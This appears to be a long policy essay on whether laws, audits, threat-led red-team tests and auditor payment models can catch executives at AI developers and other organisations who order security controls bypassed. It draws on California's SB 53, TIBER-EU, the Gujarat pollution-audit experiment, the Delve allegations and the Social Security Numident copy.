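California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes insiders of any rank. But if company policy lets the chief executive authorize a transfer, one made on the chief executive's orders may not count as "unauthorized", much as an order to open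 an account can satisfy SOC 2's definition of authorization.

SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, and to send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. No product certificate has a similar requirement. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That definition would cover an executive using a model to help build a biological weapon, but not one quietly biasing a chatbot's political answers, and it might not cover the early steps of a coup. The law also requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

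SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, so a company could make a restraint on its own leaders legally enforceable by including it in its framework. Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives does not automatically become enforceable this way, because Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections against unauthorized access to models and misuse of them, including by "sophisticated actors". That phrase could include insiders but more naturally refers to spies. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so it has much the same strengths and the same problem of defining what counts as authorized. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

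California's law treats leaders as possible wrongdoers most clearly in its rules on whistleblowing. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches of the law, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 has an equivalent rule about who receives reports.

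The exception removes only the duty to inform the accused, so a colleague loyal to the accused who receives the report could still pass it on. The channel is also limited to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who learned that the chief executive had ordered monitoring switched off would probably qualify, but the infrastructure engineer who received the order might not.

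## Whether penetration tests and red teams ever play an executive

If the chief executive phones an engineer and asks them to switch off monitoring, the engineer may have only minutes to decide what to do. An auditor who reads policies and samples records learns little about how the engineer would respond. Testers could learn more by staging such a call and watching what the engineer does.

Companies already test their security with simulated attacks. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team does the same to a whole organisation, and may deceive staff as well as attack computers. In a threat-led penetration test, testers attack live systems while imitating particular adversaries, chosen using intelligence about who is likely to attack.

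### The European rules

The European Central Bank (ECB) introduced TIBER-EU, its framework for threat-led tests, in 2018. The current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is guidance that national authorities may adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms that the authorities select to run these tests, normally at least once every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details and closely follows TIBER-EU. It covers, among others, the most important banks, stock exchanges with a large market share, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year.

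The Bank of England's scheme, CBEST, has a similar sequence. The *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2022), an older edition, puts scoping and the hiring of suppliers first, followed by threat intelligence and then the penetration test. This order doesn't show whether CBEST's testers may play an insider, but it means the firm decides what to test before the intelligence work on likely attackers begins. TIBER-EU has the same order, though the parties can revise the testers' targets later.

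DORA doesn't cover AI developers. The ECB allows any type of organisation to use TIBER-EU, so a developer could follow it voluntarily if a public authority were willing to oversee the test.

### Who orders a test and who knows about it

Under DORA, a test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank's management body, usually its board, appoints a control team lead, who assembles a small team and runs the test. The bank hires an outside threat intelligence provider to work out who might attack it, and red team testers to carry out the attacks. Large banks under the ECB's direct supervision must use outside testers. The authority assigns a test manager, who is independent of the control team and follows the test throughout. Nobody tells the blue team, the staff who defend the bank's systems, about the test.

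Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers those large banks, the testers and the control team agree the rules of engagement. The testers then write a plan that lists the permitted and forbidden techniques and sets ethical limits on social engineering (tricking people rather than machines). Both the control team and the authority must approve the plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also has testers explain how they will protect the privacy of the people involved.

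The management body approves the scope of the test and is accountable for its safe conduct, and the control team must keep that body informed of progress and risks. The control team usually includes a senior executive, typically the chief operating officer or the head of technology or security, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025). Several of the people an executive scenario might portray would therefore know about the test in advance, and one of them would help run it.

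The reporting rules are better than those for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Within four weeks of the last attack, the testers report to the control team, which passes the report to the blue team and the test manager. The blue team writes its own report. The bank then writes a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses, and sends both to the authority. Executives would find it hard to leave an embarrassing result out of the summary, because the test manager has already seen both teams' reports and received weekly updates during the attacks.

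### How the testers' adversary is chosen

The threat intelligence provider drafts a long list of scenarios, generally at least six. The control team lead selects three or more after considering the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views and what the testers think is feasible. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the bank's systems or data. The authority then approves the provider's report, which describes the chosen scenarios.

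The method in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) favours outside attackers. The threat intelligence provider ranks possible attackers by intent and capability and supports each assessment with evidence. The attackers in the worked example are two criminal gangs and a group of state-backed hackers. The provider can study such groups' earlier attacks, but it has no similar record for a chief executive who has never misused a system.

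Neither the Commission's regulation nor the ECB's guidance on scenarios mentions insiders, so insider scenarios are allowed but not required. Under the regulation, the provider profiles malicious actors, each of which may be a "specific individual/group or generic class", which could include a chief executive. The ECB's guidance treats important employees as possible victims, and has the provider ask which staff an attacker might target because of their roles and privileged access.

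A determined test manager could still get an executive considered as an attacker. The ECB expects the provider to explain why it excluded other categories of attacker, so the test manager could ask for a written reason for leaving out the bank's own leaders. One of the selected scenarios may also be a "scenario-X", which doesn't have to be based on threat intelligence. The regulation allows it to involve a "potentially fictive threat", and an improper order from the chief executive would easily qualify. However, the control team lead, whom the management body appointed, selects the scenarios. The authority could refuse to approve a threat report it considered inadequate, but the regulation doesn't let it choose the scenarios.

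The rules have no insider role, so they set no starting access for one. If the control team and the authority agree, testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login or a connection to the internal network. A tester with an ordinary employee's account is close to playing a junior insider. None of the attackers in the ECB's worked example has an executive's seniority.

The ECB advises against leg-ups that disable security controls, so the control team should not switch off monitoring to help the testers. A tester could still try to persuade an administrator to switch it off, because that would be part of the attack.

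NIST's catalogue is much less specific. Control CA-8(2) requires red-team exercises that simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise an organisation's systems, under applicable rules of engagement. NIST's discussion includes social engineering by email, by telephone and in conversation, so a fake call from the chief executive would count. But the organisation chooses which exercises to run, and CA-8(2) doesn't require outside approval. A company could choose a single round of emails that pretend to come from a delivery firm.

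### Stolen accounts, impostors and real orders

People can easily confuse three exercises that involve an executive. The examples below are invented.

In a stolen-account exercise, testers obtain the chief executive's login and use it to reach a server that stores model weights. The exercise shows whether the company monitors executives' accounts and whether anybody responds to an alert. The results partly apply to a chief executive who misuses their own account, since the logs may look much the same. But if an analyst phones to ask about the activity, a chief executive whose login was stolen will deny responsibility, and the analyst will lock the account. A chief executive who is copying the weights will say that everything is fine, and the analyst may well close the alert.

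In an impersonation exercise, a tester phones the accounts department, claims to be the finance chief and asks for an urgent payment. The exercise tests whether staff check who is calling. The right response is to hang up and ring the finance chief on a known number. TIBER-EU tests can include this kind of deception by email, by telephone or in person, provided the bank has examined the legal position.

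In a real-order exercise, the testers arrange for the actual chief executive to tell an engineer to disable monitoring for the weekend. Calling back to check the caller's identity doesn't help, because the chief executive will confirm the order. The engineer has to recognise that the order is improper, refuse or delay it, and report it to somebody the chief executive does not control.

The ECB's guidance on scenarios and the Commission's regulation contain no real-order exercise. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because these documents are instructions rather than records of tests. Participants also refer to each tested firm by a code name and restrict access to the detailed reports, so a bank could have run one without the public hearing of it.

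### What compliance rates can show

An impersonation exercise shows what share of employees did what the fake executive asked, but TIBER-EU doesn't require anyone to publish that figure. The test summary doesn't have to include it either. Authorities analyse the results across firms and may share anonymised findings.

Even a reliable failure rate would be little help in predicting how employees respond to real orders from an executive. Suppose testers imitate the chief executive in calls to 40 employees. Six comply, so the company records a failure rate of 15%. Thirty call the chief executive's office, learn that the request is fake and refuse. The other four refuse because the request breaks the rules, whoever is making it. The test doesn't show whether the thirty would have complied if the office had confirmed the request.

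If the chief executive had really given the order, the office would have confirmed it to the 30 who checked. If all of them had then complied, along with the six who obeyed the impostor, the failure rate would have been 90%. Some of the 30 might have refused even a confirmed order, so the failure rate for a real order could be anywhere between the test result and 90%. Testers could narrow the range by recording why each person refused. The four who objected to the request itself are the best evidence of how staff would treat a real order, but a report that gives only the failure rate doesn't separate them from the 30 who doubted the caller's identity.

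The average can also mislead, because a leader may need only one willing administrator. Suppose four people can switch off monitoring and each would refuse a real order 60% of the time. If their decisions were independent, all four would refuse about 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power), so a chief executive who asked them one after another would succeed about 87% of the time. In practice, the chance of success could be higher, since the chief executive may know whom to ask first, or lower, if the first person to refuse also reports the order.

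### Obstacles to testing a real order

An executive who authorises a real-order exercise can still take part in it, knowing about it and reading from a script, because the exercise tests the subordinates. It may be possible to run the other two exercises without telling the chief executive. The ECB's guide for large banks limits knowledge of a test to the control team and "relevant members of the management body", though a chief executive who sits on that body would normally learn of the test when the body approves its scope.

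A more serious problem is that a chief executive who planned to misuse the company's systems could refuse to take part or agree only to a very easy version. Or the executive might welcome the exercise, because its results would show which engineers obey. To prevent that, the company could send the names of those who complied to someone outside management and give executives only the totals. It would also have to prevent executives from passing off a real order as another exercise. An engineer who suspects a test should still report the order, and the person who receives the report should know whether a test is under way.

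The legal position is also awkward. The ECB notes that a contract and the bank's full consent remove many of the legal concerns about testers' deceptions, but it still expects a thorough legal analysis and prohibits illegal acts. If the test uses a real order, an engineer who complies may turn off a control on a live system because someone with apparent authority asked. The control team can halt a test at any time and could arrange to block the change before it takes effect.

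Stopping an engineer who resists is harder to justify. The ECB lists reports to the financial supervisor or the police among the escalations that the control team should interrupt. This prevents a false alarm in an ordinary test, but in a real-order exercise such a report might be exactly what a conscientious engineer should make. The company could avoid having to stop the report by telling the supervisor about the exercise beforehand. Under DORA, the authority already knows about the test.

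These exercises could also damage trust between staff and management. The ECB wants testers' contracts to forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. The Commission's regulation also lists forbidden activities, but does not include these. A script in which the chief executive threatened to dismiss the engineer would go against the ECB's guidance, even though a real leader might make that threat. A politer script would put less pressure on staff, so they would probably seem more resistant than they are.

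Employees who obeyed might reasonably feel that the company had tricked them into breaking its rules. The ECB treats its tests as learning exercises, with no pass or fail, and has the testers and defenders review the attack together afterwards. A company could do the same and promise not to discipline anyone for what they did in the exercise.

A discussion would avoid most of these problems. After the attacks, the regulation requires the testers and the blue team to work together on topics they have chosen, including, where relevant, issues they could not test live. According to the ECB, this can be as simple as a table-top discussion, in which people talk through a scenario. The control team could ask the engineers what they would do if the chief executive called and told them to switch off monitoring. Most would probably say they would refuse, which would be poor evidence of how they would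 behave under pressure. But the discussion would also show whether they knew whom to tell, and an engineer who doesn't know that beforehand is unlikely to work it out during the call.

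## Experiments and market evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit

A security auditor who learns that a chief executive had monitoring switched off must still decide whether to report it. The chief executive's company is usually paying for the report and can hire someone else next year. Certifiers' rules treat this as a threat to impartiality but don't change who pays. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, then checked whether the auditors told the truth.

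### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler exhaust, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

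Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Under this system, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the required samples cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

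- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

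If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that the colleges check at least one of those visits is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

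The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. This is the most worrying result for security audits because it suggests that an auditor's qualifications and professional code may not be enough when the client controls the next contract.

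Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the effect comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they argue that the extreme readings were genuine.

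The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to more honest reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

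### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses. Testing each part separately would have needed a much larger sample.

The evidence that the bonuses made auditors more honest is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay, but this compares one year with the next, so something else could have changed at the same time. There are also tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a recent back-check.

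Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could still invent the readings and keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that paying auditors from another source is enough. An AI developer could pay its auditor through a foundation but still choose the auditor, which would leave most of the old incentive in place.

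### How far plants resemble security controls

The closest resemblance is in the auditor's incentives. If someone else assigned the auditor and set the fee, a finance chief could no longer get a report softened by hinting about the contract's renewal.

Pollution audits and security audits also share a practical weakness, because the client usually knows the date in advance. A plant can run its pollution controls for the day, and a company can turn its security monitoring back on.

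Security controls are often harder to recheck than pollution readings, though. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a college can repeat the measurement. Some security facts are similar, such as how many people have administrator accounts on a research cluster. But if an executive has monitoring switched off for a weekend, a second auditor who looks ten days later will find it running again.

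A more fundamental limit is that the back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors. If a plant discharged a poisonous metal that wasn't on the list, even honest auditors and back-checkers would miss it. Similarly, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits don't usually test for orders from leaders, so better incentives alone would give customers more truthful results on what the audits already test but wouldn't add that test.

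A back-check scheme for AI developers would also need to cover most audits, perhaps all of them, because there are only a few frontier developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. An auditor with two clients, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, could invent both sets of results and face only a 36% chance that either would be checked.

Assigning a new auditor every year would also be expensive, since each new auditor would need time to understand the developer's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

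Gujarat's regulator also had the power to penalize plants severely, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten. A company with a bad SOC 2 report may lose customers, but it won't have its utilities cut off. A truthful report about a chief executive may change little unless it reaches somebody who can impose a serious penalty.

### Ratings, reputation and opinion shopping

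Opinion shopping is hard to measure from ordinary market data because nobody sees the opinion a rejected auditor would have given. A company that changes auditors and then gets a cleaner report may have found a lenient auditor or fixed its problems.

Credit ratings partly avoid this difficulty, since several agencies may rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in the companies' finances can't easily explain this, since both agencies rated the same companies. But the researchers didn't assign clients at random, and companies that bring in more business may also be harder to rate.

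Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang (2011), compared two teams within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Ratings are forecasts of default, so neither study directly measures whether an auditor would conceal a broken control. But both fit the pattern in Gujarat, where commercial interest was associated with more favourable opinions.

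The main argument for letting clients choose their auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect, because an audit firm's reports would lose their value if customers stopped trusting it. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors. They add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

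Reputation also depends on customers reading the reports closely enough to notice poor work. Accusations against a compliance company in 2026 suggest that some customers don't read them that closely.

### The Delve allegations

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of its customers alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company faked compliance by supplying invented evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions in advance, and using audit firms that signed whatever they received.

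The main evidence is a set of leaked draft reports, including 494 drafts of SOC 2 reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 were nearly identical. DeepDelver's count shows only that 493 of them share one sentence about security software. After comparing reports side by side, DeepDelver also argues that almost everything except the company's signature, brief description and diagrams came from a template. But shared sentences alone are weak evidence of fraud, since companies that use the same controls may describe them in the same words.

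The test results are stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, all 259 type 2 drafts stated that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted former customers' data. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million. Some drafts also contained the auditor's final conclusion before the company had supplied a description of itself.

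The files were drafts, so the explanation may be innocent. An auditor might have replaced the standard wording after doing the tests. Ruling this out would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It adds that overlap in wording is normal, and that the pre-written board minutes and policies were starting points for customers to edit.

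In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and conceded that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audit work. These are substantial changes, but Kaushik didn't admit to fabricating evidence. He said the leak was a targeted cyberattack and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots. The founders repeated their denial in a video on 3 April, according to The Tech (2026). Y Combinator, an early investor, removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways".

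Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, points out that state boards govern individual accountants and the SEC gets involved when public companies are affected. It is less clear who should investigate when private companies use SOC 2 reports to win contracts.

On 1 February, before the allegations became public, an article listed by AICPA & CIMA warned in its title that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the credibility of SOC 2 work. AICPA's guidance for peer reviewers also covers risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The article and the guidance concern SOC 2 work in general and are not findings about Delve.

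The reports of legal action contain little reliable detail. WeMoral mentions a class action without naming the court or the defendant. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes legal claims over a data breach at another start-up, Mercor, and connects the breach to Delve. The article treats the allegations as proven and advertises a discount on another company's compliance software, so it is a poor guide to what a court might decide. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) is more careful, and notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also face liability.

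Even if every allegation is true, reporting tests that nobody did is a different problem from running an audit that ignores leaders. An honest accountant could do all the tests and never ask about a chief executive's orders. Back-checks would help a great deal against fabrication, since a second accountant could ask directors whether a board meeting had really taken place, but they would do little about the chief executive's orders if neither accountant was required to ask about them.

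The two problems overlap in DeepDelver's allegation that customers could adopt minutes of board meetings that never happened. Such minutes could conceal that a company has no working board to restrain its chief executive.

DeepDelver says their own employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them, and that it benefited when some customers accepted its report without reading it. If this is accurate, the company was not simply a victim, because it wanted a favourable report, as the plants in Gujarat did, and had little reason to complain until stricter customers asked for proof.

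### Other ways to pay auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI developers' safety and security, and an appendix covers the risks of having the developers pay. Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for outside assessments. The alternatives listed in the appendix are insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry-wide levies, and combinations of these. The appendix describes insurers and regulators as especially promising but recommends no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. It doesn't set out the drawbacks of each, though several are fairly clear.

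Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate information about risk, since they pay when something goes wrong, but only for the losses they cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one, so the insurer has too little reason to pay for audits that would prevent the larger disaster. A policy might also exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the company's leaders. And if the developer chooses its insurer, it can look for one with undemanding auditors, which moves opinion shopping from the auditor to the insurer. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, so they have a commercial interest in this option.

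A fund run by a regulator is closest to what the researchers tested in Gujarat, especially if the regulator also assigns the auditors. Its main drawback is that it gives the government more influence over the audits. Officials might favour a national champion, or use the threat of a harsh audit to get special access to a company's models. The fund would also need a reliable budget and staff who could recognise poor technical work.

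Business customers have a direct interest in whether a developer protects their data. They have less interest in the security of its research cluster, and each would prefer that other customers pay to audit it. A hospital might pay to find out whether the developer's executives can read patients' records, but it is unlikely to pay for interviews with engineers about who can copy an unreleased model.

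A levy would spread the cost across the industry. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer earning $10 billion a year would pay $10 million. It would be hard to decide who controls the money. If the largest developers' executives sat on the body that appointed the auditors, the companies would still be choosing their own auditors, but collectively. An independent body would be better, but someone would have to appoint its members and protect them from the companies that fund it.

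Combining these sources would make the auditor less dependent on any one of them. For instance, a levy could pay for the audits, an independent body could assign the auditors, and insurers could receive the results. But this would be complicated, and each participant might assume another was checking the quality of the work.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend safeguards that would help regardless of who pays the auditor. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that make opinion shopping harder, and observe waiting periods before moving between audit firms and AI developers. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. But many auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they risked losing their accreditation, so this body would need to re-examine some audits instead of relying on the threat of revocation.

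None of these payment models deals with the developer's control over access. Outside assessments are mostly voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid damaging findings because they want access to the next model. An assessor funded entirely by a charity could feel the same pressure. Auditors would therefore need a right of access that the developer's leaders can't withdraw. Even a legal duty to submit to an audit may not be enough. In Gujarat, plants that failed to file a report risked closure, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed nothing in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

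## Cases in which leaders ordered or approved a bypass

The evidence on what happens when an organisation's own leaders want to bypass a control comes from individual cases; the Gujarat experiment did not test this. The best documented case is at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), where officials copied one of the government's most sensitive databases in 2025 despite a written warning from their own security staff.

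### The Social Security database

The database, called Numident, holds the information people give when they apply for a Social Security card, including names, birth dates and parents' names. The agency has issued more than 548 million numbers, according to *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says* (Nehamas, 2025). In early 2025, staff joined the agency from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a government initiative associated with Elon Musk, and people connected with DOGE took senior posts in the agency's technology office.

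Most of the evidence comes from Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer. In August 2025, his lawyers sent Congress the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), with more than two dozen pages of internal emails and memos. Borges learned about many of the events second-hand, so the documents are stronger evidence than his conclusions about which laws his colleagues broke.

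On 10 June 2025, four days after the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on DOGE's access, DOGE engineer John Solly asked for a cloud environment that could receive a copy of Numident. By the next day the request included full administrative access, which agency policy reserved for the Division of Infrastructure Services.

Career staff gave the request a risk score of 15, or "very high" on the agency's scale. They warned that unauthorized access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact" on beneficiaries, and that administrators of the new environment could make its contents public or install unapproved services. They recommended that the project avoid using production data (the live records), involve the infrastructure division, and get a formal authorization to operate.

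On 16 June the acting chief information security officer, Joe Cunningham, emailed the assessment to Aram Moghaddassi, the agency's new chief information officer. Cunningham called the request high-risk and noted that policy required the chief information officer's signature to accept the risk. The decision therefore fell to Moghaddassi, who had come from DOGE, the group that wanted the access.

A week later officials approved the administrative access but held back the data until they worked out how to monitor it. On 25 June Cunningham asked Michael Russo, another senior official aligned with DOGE, to authorize the transfer, and pointed out that nobody had anonymized the records. Nehamas reports that Russo replied "Approved" within half an hour. Another employee then wrote that a colleague would transfer the copy shortly.

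Moghaddassi signed a provisional authorization to operate on 15 July. He had decided that the "business need is higher than the security risk", and wrote, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation."

Cunningham did not refuse, but he warned his superiors, asked about monitoring and obtained a signature, as the policy required. Nobody needed to forge a record or evade a login check, and the signature would have satisfied an auditor who checked only for one.

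A more careful auditor might have noticed that Russo approved the transfer 20 days before Moghaddassi signed, although a federal system needs its authorization before it starts operating. The auditor might also have asked who controlled the environment. In August an employee told Borges that two cloud accounts belonging to Moghaddassi were self-administered, outside the infrastructure division's management, and contained live data. If that is right, Moghaddassi accepted a risk that came partly from his own accounts, much like the chief executive in the ISO/IEC 27001 example.

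### Earlier orders and refusals

According to the Government Accountability Project, acting commissioner Michelle King resigned in February 2025 after refusing to give DOGE large amounts of protected information. Even so, DOGE staff had access to the agency's data by March.

On 20 March a federal court temporarily barred that access, and staff began removing it. According to information Borges received later, senior career officials with administrator privileges were told on the evening of 21 March to restore it for two DOGE employees. The officials granted all 42 access profiles requested, some of which gave the two more access than they had before the court's order. On 24 March the agency's security office removed the profiles that lacked formal requests.

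Borges's lawyers do not identify who gave the instruction. The episode suggests that a separate office can undo an improper order within days by checking access against written requests, but this check would not have helped in June, when the leaders supplied the written approval.

### The agency's reply

The agency denied that the copy had put anyone's information at risk. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers*, it described the environment as long-standing and "walled off from the internet", and said it knew of no compromise. It also told reporters that high-level career officials had administrative access, with oversight by the information security team. In September 2025, an internal review found that the database remained secure and that nobody had hacked or leaked it.

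Borges complained that nobody independent could see what the people with access to the data were doing with it, and a barrier against the internet does not address that. He had not alleged that anyone stole the data. The two sides do contradict each other about who administered the environment. The employee's August email supports Borges, but it is one person's brief description, and the public documents do not show how the accounts were monitored in practice.

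Borges had raised the matter with his superiors on 6 August and then asked several offices for records. Some employees answered, but he learned that the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to respond to him. As chief data officer, he was supposed to have full visibility into such systems, but he could not find out what had happened to the agency's most important database.

### What the annual audit reported

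Federal law requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's information security. SSA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, hired Ernst & Young to do it, so the officials responsible for the copy did not choose the auditor. The inspector general's report, *The Social Security Administration's Information Security Program and Practices* (2025), summarises the results as of 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Moghaddassi's memo.

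Ernst & Young rated the security programme "Not Effective". The programme had received the same rating every year since at least 2021, so the rating is not clear evidence of a successful warning. Its rating for data protection and privacy was 4 out of 5, which counts as effective and was unchanged from the year before. This rating was the average of two measures, one at level 3 and one at level 5.

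The auditors tested 22 systems at headquarters and controls at three regional offices. The public summary does not mention DOGE or the copy of Numident, and it does not list the 22 systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cloud environment was among them. The auditors' detailed findings went to the agency's management. The inspector general stated that leaving information out of the summary did not conceal "improper or illegal practices". This is evidence that the auditors did not find an unlawful copy and withhold that finding, but it does not show whether they looked for one.

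Some of the recommendations were related to the problem. Ernst & Young recommended that the agency follow a standardized process for accepting and monitoring risks and improve its oversight of user accounts. It also found that the agency had not fully implemented its event logging requirements. Anyone who knew about the July memo would see why these mattered, but someone who read only the summary would take them for routine issues.

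### Court filings and investigations since then

In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier statements in a lawsuit over DOGE's access. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions and retirees' group that had sued, forwarded the correction to the appeals court. It mostly concerns March 2025, and covers several things the agency had not known or had not told the court:

- DOGE team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved, from 7 to 17 March. The agency could not determine exactly what they had shared, or whether it was still there.
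- One member emailed an encrypted file, probably containing the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in a senior DOGE adviser outside the agency. The agency could not open the file to check.
- One member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. He did not use the agency's approval procedure.
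- One member searched personal records on the morning of 24 March, after the court had barred access.

In March 2025 the chief information officer assured the court that the agency continuously monitored its network. Yet the agency learned of the Cloudflare links only through a review of records it obtained in or after October, at least six months after the sharing ended. It still maintains that the assurance was accurate.

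The correction does not mention the cloud copy of Numident and concerns different events from Borges's main allegation. Some later accounts, including American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), still treat it as confirmation of that allegation. It makes his account more believable only indirectly, by showing that the agency had been wrong about DOGE's access before.

The agency's commissioner, Bisignano (2026), told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in February that an exhaustive search had found no evidence that data reached the political group. He identified the person who signed the agreement as the former acting chief information officer, and credited new leadership with better controls. But the request for the copy, Russo's approval and Moghaddassi's memo all came under the new leadership, after Bisignano took office on 7 May 2025.

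Bisignano also cited the yearly security audits as reassurance and reported that the agency had cut its open audit recommendations from 180 to 105. That reduction is an achievement, but it measures how fast the agency fixes problems auditors have already found. He described an authorization process in which staff assess controls and identify gaps before the agency uses any information. In June 2025, a senior official approved the transfer even though staff had identified the gaps.

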